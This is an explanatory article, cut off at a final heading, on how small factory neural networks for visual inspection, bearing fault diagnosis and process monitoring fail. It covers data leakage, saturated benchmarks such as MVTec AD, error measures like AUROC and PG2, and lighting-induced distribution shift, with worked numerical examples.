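# How small task-specific neural networks fail in factories: generalisation, interpretability and attacks

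## The models, their factory jobs and how their errors are counted

Many factories use small neural networks to find defective products, failing machines and processes running abnormally. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which a training program sets by working through examples. These networks are narrow models, meaning that each does one task, usually on one product, machine or line. The OECD interviewed European firms and business associations between December 2024 and April 2025 and called the use of AI in EU manufacturing modest and highly fragmented. Narrow models have a reputation for limited generalisation, poor interpretability and vulnerability to attacks, the three weaknesses listed in *Large Scale Foundation Models for Intelligent Manufacturing Applications* (Zhang, Dereck and colleagues, 2023).

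### Three factory jobs and one from enterprise IT

In visual inspection, a camera photographs each part and the model decides whether the part is good. Audi uses a tool called IRIS at two assembly plants to check that each vehicle has the right technical label, in the right language, on the right component and in the right position. Employees still make spot checks. *Supervised Anomaly Detection for Complex Industrial Images* (Baitieva, Hurych and colleagues, 2024), from the car-parts supplier Valeo, presents a harder case. Its dataset contains 5,000 photographs from a real production line of one component, a piezoelectric disc with two wires soldered to it. The component can have more than 20 types of defect. Some are damage, such as a crack or a burn. Others are "logical" defects, in which nothing is broken but a wire is missing, bent too far or in the wrong place. Human inspectors traditionally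 do this work, and a 1983 study cited in the paper found that they overlook up to 25% of cases for some defect types.

Fault diagnosis means identifying the faulty part of a machine from sensor signals such as vibration. The usual example is a rolling bearing, the assembly of rings and balls in which a shaft turns. A pit in one of the rings causes a small shock each time a ball passes over it, and a sensor on the housing records the pattern. The model uses a stretch of that signal to determine whether the bearing is healthy and, if not, whether the damage is in the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* that early detection reduces unplanned stoppages and helps a plant schedule repairs.

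A chemical process may have nothing to photograph, so the model monitors temperatures, pressures, flows and liquid levels and flags combinations that look abnormal. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues, 2025) notes that virtually all industrial process control systems already include some automatic anomaly detection, although human operators still play a major part. Much of the research uses the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated plant from 1993. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that outputs 53 variables every three minutes and can produce 20 faults. It has separate models for detecting that something is wrong and for diagnosing which fault it is.

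Companies use the same kinds of model on their computer systems, under the name AIOps. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) studies two such models, one that predicts disk failures and one that predicts failures of computing jobs. For *Time to Retrain?* (2024), Pham, Premkumar and colleagues worked with the telecoms company Ericsson on a model that looks for anomalies in routers. The inputs are logs and measurements instead of photographs, but the models can make the same two mistakes, raising an unnecessary alarm or missing a failure.

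### A classifier trained on labelled faults

An engineer who has examples of every fault can train a classifier. Each training example is a pair: an input *x*, such as an image or a second of vibration, and a label *y*, such as "good" or "inner-ring fault". The network turns *x* into a score for each possible label. A formula called the loss function, *L*, assigns a penalty that grows as the scores depart from the correct label. The training program then changes the parameters in many small steps so as to reduce the average penalty over all *N* examples:

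(1/*N*) × Σ *L*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

where *f* is the network. A low average on these examples proves little, since a network can reach it by memorising them. Engineers therefore measure performance on a separate test set that played no part in training.

A model can give one part more than one fault label. Vieira and colleagues replaced the usual single choice from a list with a separate yes-or-no output for each fault type, so their model can detect both faults when both rings of a bearing are damaged.

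A classifier's main limitation is that its training does not prepare it for faults that had no label. Of the 1,000 defective parts in the test set of Valeo photographs, 165 had rare defects that were absent from the training set, including a burned wire and an unnecessary extra wire. Baitieva and colleagues found that their classifier separated good parts from familiar defects well but gave the unfamiliar defects scores too low for detection.

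### An anomaly detector trained on good parts

The alternative is an anomaly detector, a model that is trained only on defect-free examples and scores how far a new example departs from them. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, a widely used design for images.

1. The engineer takes a network that somebody else has already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, and leaves its parameters as they are.
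2. The network processes a photograph of a good part. PatchCore ignores the network's final verdict, which would concern everyday objects, and reads out values from its middle layers. These describe the image patch by patch. Each patch becomes a feature vector, a list of numbers that captures local texture and shape, averaged with its immediate neighbours so that small shifts in position matter less.
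3. The vectors from all the good photographs go into a store, the memory bank. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction (2026)* gives typical numbers: 784 patches per image, and so some 200,000 vectors from 200 to 300 images.
4. A thinning step discards near-duplicates. It repeatedly keeps the vector that lies farthest from those already kept, until the bank has shrunk to, say, 1% of its size.
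5. For a new part, PatchCore computes the vector of each patch and its distance to the nearest vector in the bank. The largest of these distances determines the score of the whole image, because one bad patch is enough to make a part defective.
6. If the score is above a threshold, the system rejects the part.

Leaving aside a small correction that Roth and colleagues apply for rare but normal patches, the score of an image *x* with memory bank *M* is

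*s*(*x*) = max over patches *p* of *x* ( min over *m* in *M* of ‖*p* − *m*‖ )

Colouring each patch of the photograph according to its distance also produces a heatmap, which shows the regions that contributed to the score.

The network is generic, and only the memory bank and the threshold are specific to the product. The detector still works well under controlled conditions. On MVTec AD, a public benchmark of 15 products and materials, Roth and colleagues reported that it misclassified 42 of 1,725 test images with the bank thinned to 25%, and 49 with it thinned to 1%. The 1% bank took 0.17 seconds per image, compared with 0.6 seconds for the full bank. The error counts are somewhat optimistic because they assume the threshold that best suits those same test images, while a factory has to fix its threshold beforehand.

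The threshold has to be chosen separately from the distances. One common rule needs only normal examples. It scores some that were held back from training and sets the threshold at the mean of those scores plus three standard deviations. Ammar Khodja and colleagues did this for an autoencoder, the usual neural anomaly detector for sensor data. An autoencoder compresses the readings into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds them. It is trained only on fault-free operation, so it should rebuild normal readings closely and abnormal ones badly. A rebuilding error above the threshold sets off the alarm.

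Accuracy depended heavily on the fault, at about 86% when the plant lost one of its feeds and about 10% for one of the faults that the benchmark lists as unknown. A set of plain linear regressions, each predicting one sensor from the others, beat the autoencoder on all 17 faults in the comparison. At least on simulated data, a neural network is not the best tool for every such job.

### Why defects are scarce and each product gets its own model

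Factories make few defective parts, so there are few to photograph. If one part in a thousand is defective, collecting 1,000 defective examples means inspecting about a million parts. That takes ten days on a line that makes 100,000 parts a day, but more than five years on one that makes 500. Even on the faster line, rare defect types may still be missing, and someone has to find and label the defects that do appear.

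Companies are also reluctant to publish the data they have. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) cite both rarity and commercial sensitivity as reasons for the shortage, and note that researchers have often damaged objects by hand in a laboratory to get round it. Chemical engineers face a similar problem. According to Arweiler and colleagues, companies have abundant process data, but academic researchers cannot get access to them. The team therefore built a small distillation plant and deliberately caused faults in it over 119 experiments.

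The way anomaly detectors work largely explains why each product gets its own model. The memory bank defines what counts as normal, and a patch that is normal on one product may be a defect on another. If one bank covered both products, the defective patch would lie close to a stored vector and get a low anomaly score. The same problem arises with process data, even within a single plant. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems (2026)* compares two operating modes of the Tennessee Eastman plant, one making equal masses of two products and the other making them in a ratio of 90 to 10. Normal flows, pressures and temperatures differ between the two modes. Some models do cover several products, but Baitieva and colleagues, who surveyed the field in 2025, judged that these perform worse than single-product models and tested every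 method on one category of object at a time.

### The error measures

A model that sorts parts into good and defective can make two kinds of mistake. A false reject is a good part that the model marks as defective, and an escape is a defective part that it passes as good. The false reject rate is the share of good parts rejected, and the escape rate is the share of defective parts passed. For a given model, raising the threshold for rejecting a part leads to fewer false rejects but more escapes.

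The two mistakes are rarely equally serious. A false reject leads to a second look or a scrapped part, while an escape may let a defective part reach a customer or leave a worn bearing in service until it seizes. The difference is greater still if the output feeds a safety function, one whose failure can directly put people at risk.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides this difference and depends on how common defects are. Public bearing datasets tend to contain far more faulty than healthy recordings, the reverse of a working plant. Vieira and colleagues point out that a model can therefore call every healthy bearing faulty and still have high accuracy.

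Researchers therefore prefer AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of defects caught against the share of good parts rejected as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a random defective part scores higher than a random good one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold or on how rare defects are.

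AUROC allows a direct comparison of the two designs on the Valeo component. The classifier of Baitieva and colleagues reached 95.0% when trained with 1,000 defective images, but only 78.7% with 100. PatchCore, which used no defective images, reached 88.3%. Labelled defects are therefore worth having for this part if there are many of them, but 100, spread over more than 20 defect types, were too few.

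AU-PRO, the area under the per-region overlap curve, measures how well a model locates defects, which AUROC applied to whole images does not. People first outline each defect on the test images. For a given threshold, AU-PRO averages the share of each outlined region that the heatmap covers, so a thin scratch counts as much as a large stain. It then summarises these averages over a range of thresholds, excluding those at which the heatmap would mark more than 30% of the defect-free pixels. The Valeo dataset lacks defect outlines, so AU-PRO cannot be calculated for it.

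PG2, short for "presorted good at 2%", is the share of good parts correctly passed when the threshold lets 2% of defective parts escape. It is closer than AUROC to what a production manager wants to know, because it measures how much of a plant's output can skip manual inspection at that level of risk. Two models with nearly the same AUROC can differ widely in PG2. When Baitieva and colleagues ran several detectors on the Valeo component in 2025, PatchCore had an AUROC of 88.0% and a PG2 of 16.5%, while MMR, which learns to fill in masked portions of good images, had 87.6% and 27.6%. A buyer who looked only at AUROC would have picked PatchCore, which sends more good parts to manual inspection.

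### A worked example: 100,000 parts a day

Suppose a line makes 100,000 parts a day, of which 100 (0.1%) are defective. The model has an escape rate of 2% and a false reject rate of 1%.

| | Model rejects | Model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective parts | 98 | 2 (escapes) | 100 |
| Good parts | 999 (false rejects) | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,097 | 98,903 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,097 rejected parts, only 98, or about 9%, are defective. The model has still cut the defects among passed parts from 1,000 per million to about 20, so the low percentage doesn't mean it is a bad model. The percentage is low because defects are so rare that 1% of the good parts is far more than 98% of the defective ones. If 1% of the parts were defective instead of 0.1%, the same two error rates would give 980 true rejects and 990 false ones, and a reject would be right about half the time.

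Accuracy is not a useful measure here. The model classifies 99.0% of parts correctly, but a device that passed every part would be correct for 99.9%.

Only about one in eleven rejected parts has a real defect, and the person who rechecks them can also make mistakes. At the 25% miss rate from the 1983 study, which applies only to the hardest defect types, the recheck would let through about 24 of the 98 defects among the rejects, compared with the two that the model missed. Audi, for example, reported in 2023 that its Neckarsulm site used AI to analyse around 1.5 million spot welds on 300 vehicles each shift, so that employees could focus on the possible anomalies.

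The example also assumes an optimistic false reject rate. A rate of 1% at an escape rate of 2% means a PG2 of 99%, but PatchCore reached only 16.5% on the Valeo component. At that PG2, the same line would send about 83,400 good parts a day to manual inspection. At MMR's 27.6%, it would send about 72,300.

### What the three complaints mean

There are three main complaints about these models: they make more errors when the data differ from their training data (generalisation), their outputs do not give people reasons they can use to check a verdict or act on it (interpretability), and an attacker can cause errors by altering the inputs or the training data (attacks).

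A single PatchCore station could have all three problems. If somebody replaces a lamp, the patch features of good parts can move away from those in the memory bank, and false rejects rise. The station might also correctly reject a part and highlight a solder joint in its heatmap, but the inspector cannot tell from the heatmap whether the joint is too small, burned or just shinier than usual. An intruder could also alter the camera image of a cracked part, by amounts too small for a person to notice, until the score drops below the threshold and the station accepts the part.

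Each complaint needs a different test. Engineers can measure failure on unfamiliar data by counting false rejects and escapes again on data from the new conditions. To test for attacks, they have to search for the rare inputs that fool the model, as an attacker would, because an average over ordinary parts can miss them. Error counts may not reveal a lack of usable reasons, since a verdict can be correct without the inspector understanding why. Testing for this requires people to try doing their work with the model's explanations.

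## Why benchmark accuracy overstates performance on the line

Suppose a fault-diagnosis model was 99% accurate in testing but is only 80% accurate six months after installation. The plant may have changed, for example by running its machines faster, and a good model may have got worse. Or the test may have been flawed, and the model was never more than 80% accurate in the plant. An engineer can't tell which from the sixth month's figures alone. Records from the first weeks help, because later changes in the plant can't explain errors the model was already making then.

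The two problems need different fixes. Retraining on new data can help a model that no longer suits conditions in the plant. But if the test was flawed, a retrained model may well score 99% on it again, and the engineer still won't know how the model performs on the line.

A common flaw is data leakage, where the training and test data share information that inflates the test results. Vieira and colleagues give the medical example of a model that predicts high blood pressure partly from whether the patient takes drugs for it. Such a model does well in a test but is useless for undiagnosed patients. Vieira and colleagues also cite a count of at least 294 affected papers in 17 scientific fields. Their own subject is bearings, where leakage is harder to see.

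### Splitting recordings by segment, condition or bearing

Much of the research on bearing faults uses recordings from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU). Researchers there used electrical discharges to make small pits in the rings and balls of bearings, the smallest 0.18 mm across, and ran each bearing in a motor at four loads. Each recording lasts about ten seconds. A network usually takes in a second of signal or less at a time, so one recording yields many examples, and researchers have to decide which go into the training set and which into the test set.

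Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024) explain in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* that researchers typically cut the recordings into segments and assign each segment at random to the training or test set. The fifth second of a recording may then be in the test set while the fourth and sixth are in the training set. All three come from the same bearing, at the same speed and load, with the same sensor in the same place.

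Splitting the data by operating condition can still leave the same bearings in the training and test sets, even though the test load is new. The engineer trains the model on recordings made at three loads and tests it on recordings made at a fourth. At CWRU, the same damaged bearings ran at all four loads, so every bearing in the test set is also in the training set.

A split by physical bearing puts all the recordings of a given bearing in either the training set or the test set. Vieira and colleagues argue for this split because plants replace damaged bearings during maintenance. The next fault will therefore develop in a different bearing, and the model has to detect it without having trained on any recording of that bearing in its damaged state.

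### Recognising the bearing instead of its fault

Every bearing vibrates slightly differently, whether or not it is damaged. In the CWRU data, each damaged bearing has only one fault label, so a network can predict the label correctly by identifying the bearing instead of the fault. Ordinary training does not prevent this, because the loss function depends only on the predicted label and not on which pattern in the signal produced it.

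Vieira and colleagues demonstrated the effect with invented data on 48 bearings, half of them faulty. They described each sample by 51 numbers. Three of these depend on the fault, averaging 1.5 in faulty bearings and 0 in healthy ones. Each of the other 48 corresponds to one bearing and averages 8 in samples from that bearing. All the numbers include random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Because of the noise, no method can detect these faults perfectly from the three fault numbers. The best rule takes their mean and calls the bearing faulty if it is above 0.75, halfway between 0 and 1.5. Averaging three numbers reduces the noise to 1/√3, so the highest possible accuracy is

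Φ(0.75 × √3) = Φ(1.30) ≈ 90.3%

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean.

When the test samples came from bearings in the training set, a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of all 51 numbers, scored above 90.3%. It could only have done so by using the numbers that identify the bearing. On new bearings it scored below 90.3%, and a small decision tree that could check only a few of the numbers did better, provided that the training set contained at least four bearings. Because the logistic regression had scored higher than the tree in the leaky test, an engineer who relied on that test would have installed the worse model.

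The same thing happened with a real network and real recordings. Vieira and colleagues trained the network on just three CWRU recordings, one for each fault type. On the same three bearings at other loads, its AUROC was 100% for every fault type. On other bearings, it was 94.8% for inner-ring faults, 78.7% for ball faults and 53.9%, close to chance, for outer-ring faults. The values inside the network that most influenced its predictions were similar across recordings of the same bearing but inconsistent across different bearings.

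### How common the flawed splits are

Three audits have looked at how researchers divide their data. According to Vieira and colleagues, the earliest covered studies from 2008 to 2020 and found that 40 of the 41 that used the CWRU data had a design open to this bias. *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2024) examined 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that only six split their data rigorously.

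Vieira and colleagues then checked 18 papers from 2025 themselves. Eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not state its method. Five of the 18 reported results of 100%. The sample cannot give a reliable percentage for the whole field because it is small and only ten of the papers were selected at random, all from one journal. It does show that the practice continued after several published warnings, including *Test-Training Leakage in Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Condition-Based Maintenance* (2024), which called the problem fairly widespread.

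Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had already questioned very high scores in *Deep Learning Algorithms for Bearing Fault Diagnostics* (2019), though for a different reason. They listed 31 published results on the CWRU data, 14 of them above 99%, and warned of "accuracy saturation". They attributed it to the artificial defects, which they considered much easier to detect than natural wear. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same artificial defects are hard to diagnose in bearings the model wasn't trained on.

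### Leakage or less varied training data?

Several teams compared the two kinds of split before Vieira and colleagues did, and saw accuracy fall from near 100% to roughly 40–60%. *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset* (Hendriks, Dumond and Knox, 2022) divided the recordings by the size of the pit instead of by load. Each pit size at CWRU is on a different bearing, so this also keeps the damaged bearings used in training out of the test set. According to Rosa and colleagues, accuracy fell from 95% to 53%. In another study Rosa and colleagues describe, the accuracy of one simple classifier fell less, from 85.8% to 69.5%. Both studies still trained and tested on recordings of the same healthy bearings, because CWRU recorded only one healthy pair.

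Leakage is not the only possible cause of these drops. A random split lets the model train on every bearing, whereas a bearing split reserves some for testing. If eight of 20 bearings are reserved, the model trains on only 12. Less varied training data produce a worse model, so accuracy could fall even if leakage had no effect.

Vieira and colleagues trained a model once and then changed only the test set, so differences in training cannot explain differences in its score. They used a convolutional network, which scans the signal for short patterns, on CWRU and on datasets from the universities of Ottawa and Paderborn. The table gives the network's AUROC, averaged over the fault types, when the input was the frequency spectrum of the vibration.

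| Test recordings | Ottawa | Paderborn | CWRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| From new bearings | 90.2% | 61.3% | 64.3% |
| From training bearings, at another load, speed or severity | 94.2% | 92.3% | 100.0% |
| From the unused last part of the training recordings | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The Paderborn data provide the clearest evidence. The same model does little better than guessing on new bearings, but reaches 92.3% when the test bearings also appear in the training data, even under a new operating condition. The data include 20 recordings of each bearing under each condition, and when the model was tested on other recordings of the training bearings under the same conditions, the AUROC was 100%.

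In the CWRU comparison, the new bearings also had pits of a different size from those in training, so the 36-point gap combines the effects of an unfamiliar bearing and an unfamiliar defect size. The Ottawa increase in the second row is small, but the test was also milder because only its recordings of severe damage came from bearings used in training.

Leakage can also hide which design is best. On new Paderborn bearings, the network's AUROC was 54.3% with the raw signal as input and 77.0% with the envelope spectrum, a processed version that brings out the repeated shocks from a pit. On the last part of the training recordings, the network scored above 98% with either input, so a researcher would have had no reason to process the signal.

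### Results on new bearings

The fixed-model experiment used deliberately untuned networks. To find out how well a model can do, Vieira and colleagues also tuned their models, tested each on 100 different divisions of the bearings, and added a fourth dataset, from Hanoi. They compared the network with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The forest's inputs were quantities that engineers have long calculated by hand, such as the strength of the vibration at the frequencies that a pit in each ring would cause. The table shows the AUROC with the input that worked best for the network.

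| Dataset | Bearings | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 20 | 93.1% | 85.6% |
| Paderborn | 17 | 79.6% | 69.8% |
| CWRU | 20 | 74.5% | 85.1% |
| Hanoi | 33 | 76.9% | 80.5% |

All of these are far from the near-perfect scores in the literature, and on two of the four datasets the neural network did worse than the older method. Vieira and colleagues suspect that leakage helped make neural networks popular in this field, because models with more capacity to memorise gain more when memorising raises the test score. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results of their experiment with invented data.

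How many false alarms maintenance staff get depends on the detection threshold. When the threshold is set to catch 90% of inner-ring faults, the network wrongly reports such a fault in 6.5% of the Ottawa recordings without one. For outer-ring faults in the Paderborn recordings, the figure is 60%. A model with that many false alarms would be of little use, although published results for the Paderborn dataset are often close to 100%.

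There is some contrary evidence. The Paderborn dataset's creators reported 98.3% accuracy, apparently with a strict bearing split, and two later studies also got strong results that way. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce them. Their own results on the Paderborn data had a standard deviation of 13 points across different choices of test bearings, so a favourable split may explain part of the difference.

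Training on more bearings improved the results on all four datasets. In the Ottawa experiment, Vieira and colleagues varied the number of bearings but kept the total number of training samples fixed, and the models trained on more bearings still did better. A plant collecting its own data will therefore probably benefit more from short recordings of many bearings than from long recordings of a few.

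### Near-perfect scores on MVTec AD

In visual inspection, the problem is near-perfect benchmark scores rather than how the data is split. MVTec AD, the benchmark on which PatchCore became known, comes with fixed sets of training and test images. It was an advance when it appeared in 2019, because earlier datasets consisted mostly of textures with simple defects. By 2024 the best methods had an AUROC above 99.9% on it, which leaves almost no room to tell a better method from a worse one.

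It is still widely used. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) calls it the standard benchmark for this kind of detector, and *SwinAD* (2026) uses it with two newer datasets, VisA and Real-IAD.

Baitieva and colleagues, at Valeo and Intel, ran eight anomaly detectors under identical conditions on eight other datasets. Some of these datasets contain defects that arose in production, and others contain defects made in a laboratory. The table lists the best AUROC and the best PG2 that any detector reached on each dataset. The two scores often come from different detectors.

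| Dataset | Origin of defects | Logical defects? | Best AUROC | Best PG2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPDD (metal parts) | Production | No | 96.8% | 82.8% |
| BTAD (three products) | Production | No | 95.5% | 71.5% |
| VisA (12 products) | Laboratory | No | 95.0% | 67.4% |
| SensumSODF (pills) | Production | No | 95.5% | 54.7% |
| VIADUCT (12 of 49 products) | Production or modelled on it | Yes | 86.5% | 53.5% |
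| Real-IAD (8 of 30 products) | Laboratory | No | 93.2% | 46.3% |
| MVTec LOCO (5 products) | Laboratory | Yes | 84.3% | 30.4% |
| VAD (Valeo's soldered component) | Production | Yes | 88.0% | 27.6% |

The results of Baitieva and colleagues only partly match the gap they stress between laboratory and production data. The two datasets with the highest PG2 both come from production, but MVTec LOCO, which has laboratory defects, is almost as hard as VAD. The three datasets with the lowest AUROC are the only three that contain logical defects, such as a missing wire. To catch these, a model has to detect that something normal is absent, whereas a scratch adds something abnormal to the picture.

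Two of the newer methods did particularly badly on VAD. SimpleNet reached an AUROC of 69.7% and a PG2 of 5.3%, and GLASS reached 79.2% and 10.3%, compared with 88.0% and 16.5% for the older PatchCore. Both newer methods learn to tell normal images from artificial anomalies generated during training. This works if the artificial anomalies resemble the real ones, but a missing wire is hard to imitate.

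Baitieva and colleagues found that recent methods often fell behind older ones on harder data, and concluded that the field has become biased towards MVTec AD. If MVTec AD were simply an easier test, one would expect every method to score lower on harder data but the ranking to stay roughly the same. Exceptions to the pattern include GLASS, which was the best of the eight methods on pills, and SimpleNet, which had the highest PG2 on the VIADUCT products.

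All these results are for test images taken under the same conditions as the training images. Most scores fell further when the team altered the test images or added images of defective parts to the training set.

### What a low PG2 means for a plant

A line that makes 100,000 parts a day, 100 of them defective, would still send about 94,600 good parts to the inspectors at SimpleNet's PG2 of 5.3% on VAD. The plant would save only about a twentieth of the inspection work after buying cameras, computers and a model.

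A detector's PG2 can be far lower than its AUROC because a few difficult defects determine where the threshold has to be. Suppose that 90% of defects score higher than every good part, and that the other 10% look normal to the model and get the same range of scores as good parts. The AUROC is then

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%

which sounds good. But to let only 2% of all defects escape, the plant has to catch four fifths of the ones that look normal. The threshold must be so low that four fifths of the good parts are above it too, and PG2 is 20%. Making the model better at the easy defects would not change this figure at all.

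MVTec AD is poorly suited to measuring an escape rate as low as 2%. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* lists between 30 and 141 defective test images per product, so a 2% escape rate would mean missing less than one image for the smallest set and fewer than three for the largest. The VAD test set has 1,000 defective parts, so the same rate would mean missing 20, which is enough for a rough estimate.

### Choosing the epoch and cropping the image

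Some published scores are also too high because of how researchers ran the tests. Baitieva and colleagues criticise two testing habits, but did not measure how much either raises the scores.

Some researchers evaluate a model on the test set after each epoch, or pass through the training data, and report the best result. Accuracy goes up and down between epochs, so the best result is partly luck. If a model's true accuracy is 90% throughout and somebody tests it 20 times, each time on 100 new images, the best of the 20 results will average about 95%. In practice, the test images are the same each time and the model changes little between epochs, so the gain from luck is usually smaller, but it still biases the reported accuracy upward. A factory can't pick the best epoch this way, because it has to choose a model before it knows how the model will do on future parts.

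The fair alternative is to choose the epoch using a separate validation set. Baitieva and colleagues tried this on VAD by setting aside a tenth of the training data, including defective parts. SimpleNet's AUROC was 82.5% when training stopped after about 12 epochs, compared with 68.4% after the full 160. Choosing the epoch this way raised the AUROC of two other detectors by two to three points.

Much of SimpleNet's low score on VAD came from training it for too long, which a plant with some labelled defects could have avoided. Even at 82.5%, though, it was behind PatchCore. A plant that is just starting production may have no defective parts for a validation set, and so no obvious way of knowing when to stop training.

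The other habit is cropping the edges off each image before the model processes it. Many programs do this, including, according to Baitieva and colleagues, the original PatchCore evaluation. Cropping a square image from 256 to 224 pixels a side removes 23% of its area. On a benchmark where the object is in the middle, this loses little and removes false rejects caused by something at the edge. In the VAD photographs, the component fills the whole frame, so cropping would cut off part of it, and the model could not detect a defect there.

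Shrinking images for a benchmark can also make a detector look worse than it is. Baitieva and colleagues reduced all images to 256 by 256 pixels for their main comparison. At 512 by 512, PatchCore's average PG2 on VAD, BTAD and the Real-IAD products rose from 40.9% to 60.0%, because larger images preserve small defects better. On VAD alone, PatchCore rose only from 16.5% to 21.0%, and MMR, the best detector at the lower resolution, fell from 27.6% to 10.4%. A plant would have to test both resolutions on its own parts.

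### What benchmarks are good for

Without shared datasets, each team would report results on images or recordings that nobody else could check, and comparing two methods would be nearly impossible. The critics also depend on benchmarks. Vieira and colleagues discovered the inflated scores by splitting public datasets differently, and Baitieva and colleagues drew nearly all their findings from datasets published by others.

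Better data splits and measures can correct much of this overstatement. CWRU has only one pair of healthy bearings, which seemed to make leakage unavoidable. Rosa and colleagues avoided it by giving the model a separate yes-or-no output for each fault type. The model can then learn what the absence of an inner-ring fault looks like from bearings with other faults, so all the healthy recordings can go into the test set. For images, MVTec AD 2, the successor to MVTec AD, has private test sets, which make it harder to choose an epoch by its test score. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that mainstream methods drop below 30% on the benchmark's most complex scenes, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress.

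*Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis* (Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik, 2026) defines six tests on the CWRU and Paderborn data that other teams can rerun exactly. It assigns whole recordings to training or testing before cutting them into segments, and trains each selected neural network from three random starting points because the results can depend on the start. Some of the tests proved almost too easy, while others remained hard. However, keeping recordings whole is not enough by the standard of Vieira and colleagues, because different recordings of the same bearing can still end up in both training and testing. This happens in one test that evaluates a model on CWRU bearings at a new load, since the training set includes the same damaged bearings at other loads. Another test avoids the problem by holding out complete bearings.

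A plant testing a model on its own data may not know which bearing a recording came from, since companies tend to file recordings by sensor. Vieira and colleagues suggest holding out all the recordings from certain sensors, or from groups of neighbouring sensors, because a sensor also picks up vibration from the bearing next to its own. If the model is meant for machines it has never monitored, the plant should hold out all the recordings from certain machines. That is the hardest of the three tests, because machines differ in more than their bearings. In one study that Zhang and colleagues reviewed in 2019, an ordinary network trained on one bearing dataset and tested on another averaged 53.1% accuracy, and a version designed to adapt to the new data averaged 86.3%.

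## Changes in lighting, viewpoint and product

Even a fair test on held-out bearings or parts measures a model's error rate only under the conditions in which the data were recorded. If the plant later replaces a lamp, moves a camera or starts making another version of the product, the error rate can rise.

### Two kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Each example consists of an input *x* and a correct label *y*, and a joint distribution *P*(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of every combination of the two. There is a distribution shift whenever

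*P*(*x*, *y*) in training ≠ *P*(*x*, *y*) in use

A photograph depends on the part, *s*, and on the conditions under which the camera took it, *c*, such as the lamp, the camera position and the background:

*x* = *g*(*s*, *c*)

The correct label depends only on *s*, because a cracked part is cracked under any lamp. If only the conditions change, the correct label for each part stays the same, and any new error comes from the model. If the parts change, somebody may have to decide again what counts as good. For example, a darker surface could mean that a new supplier uses a different alloy, which may be harmless, or that an oven is too hot.

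The remedies differ too. After a lighting change, an engineer can put the old lamp back, or photograph the same parts under both lamps to measure the effect directly. For a new alloy or product, the plant needs new examples of good parts. The model can't distinguish these cases itself, because its only input is *x*.

Some shifts do little harm. For example, a rise in the share of defective parts from 0.1% to 1% changes the joint distribution but not the false reject rate or the escape rate, as long as good and defective parts look the same as before.

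### Why anomaly detectors are exposed by design

An anomaly detector flags images that differ from its training images, including those of a good part under a new lamp. If it was trained only on good parts under a single lamp, it has no examples from which to learn which differences are harmless and which are harmful. A classifier has a better chance of learning this if its training set includes both good and defective parts in both bright and dim light. Brightness then doesn't help to predict the label, so training tends to give it little weight. Baitieva and colleagues also trace the detector's problem to the basic design principle of detecting minimal deviations from the training data.

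PatchCore scores an image by its most unusual patch, so a reflection on just one of 784 patches can cause a false reject.

Adding photographs taken under many lamps to the memory bank helps with those lamps, but the detector may then miss a defect that resembles a stored patch. For example, a burn mark may look like metal in shadow. Using one bank for two products has the same drawback.

### A worked example: a new lamp and an old threshold

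Suppose that good parts score 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and that the threshold is 16. This follows the common rule of three standard deviations above the mean. If the scores have a normal distribution, the false reject rate is

1 − Φ((16 − 10)/2) = 1 − Φ(3) ≈ 0.135%

A new lamp then raises the average score of good parts to 14. The threshold is now only one standard deviation above the mean, and the false reject rate is

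1 − Φ((16 − 14)/2) = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 15.9%

On a line that makes 99,900 good parts a day, false rejects go from about 135 to about 15,850.

The effect on escapes depends on how the new lamp changes the scores of defective parts. The table assumes that these scores averaged 20 under the old lamp, also with a standard deviation of 2, and that the threshold stays at 16.

| Situation | Average score, good / defective | False reject rate | Escape rate | AUROC |
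|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old lamp | 10 / 20 | 0.135% | 2.3% | 99.98% |
| New lamp raises every score by 4 | 14 / 24 | 15.9% | 0.003% | 99.98% |
| New lamp raises only the scores of good parts | 14 / 20 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 98.3% |
| Dimmer lamp makes defects harder to see | 10 / 17 | 0.135% | 30.9% | 99.3% |

When every score rises by 4, AUROC doesn't change, because the parts keep the same order. Raising the threshold to 20 would restore the old performance. When only the good parts' scores rise, AUROC falls by less than two points, even though false rejects increase more than a hundredfold. No threshold can then fully restore the old performance, because the scores of good and defective parts overlap more than before.

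The dimmer lamp is the most dangerous case. The number of rejected parts hardly changes, so nobody on the line has a reason to suspect that the network is missing almost a third of the defects.

Most experiments on distribution shift report AUROC, which measures how well a plant could do if it chose a new threshold. AUROC can stay high while the existing threshold produces thousands of false rejects. PG2 has the same limitation, since it assumes a threshold that lets exactly 2% of defects escape under the new conditions.

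### Aero-engine blades from new angles

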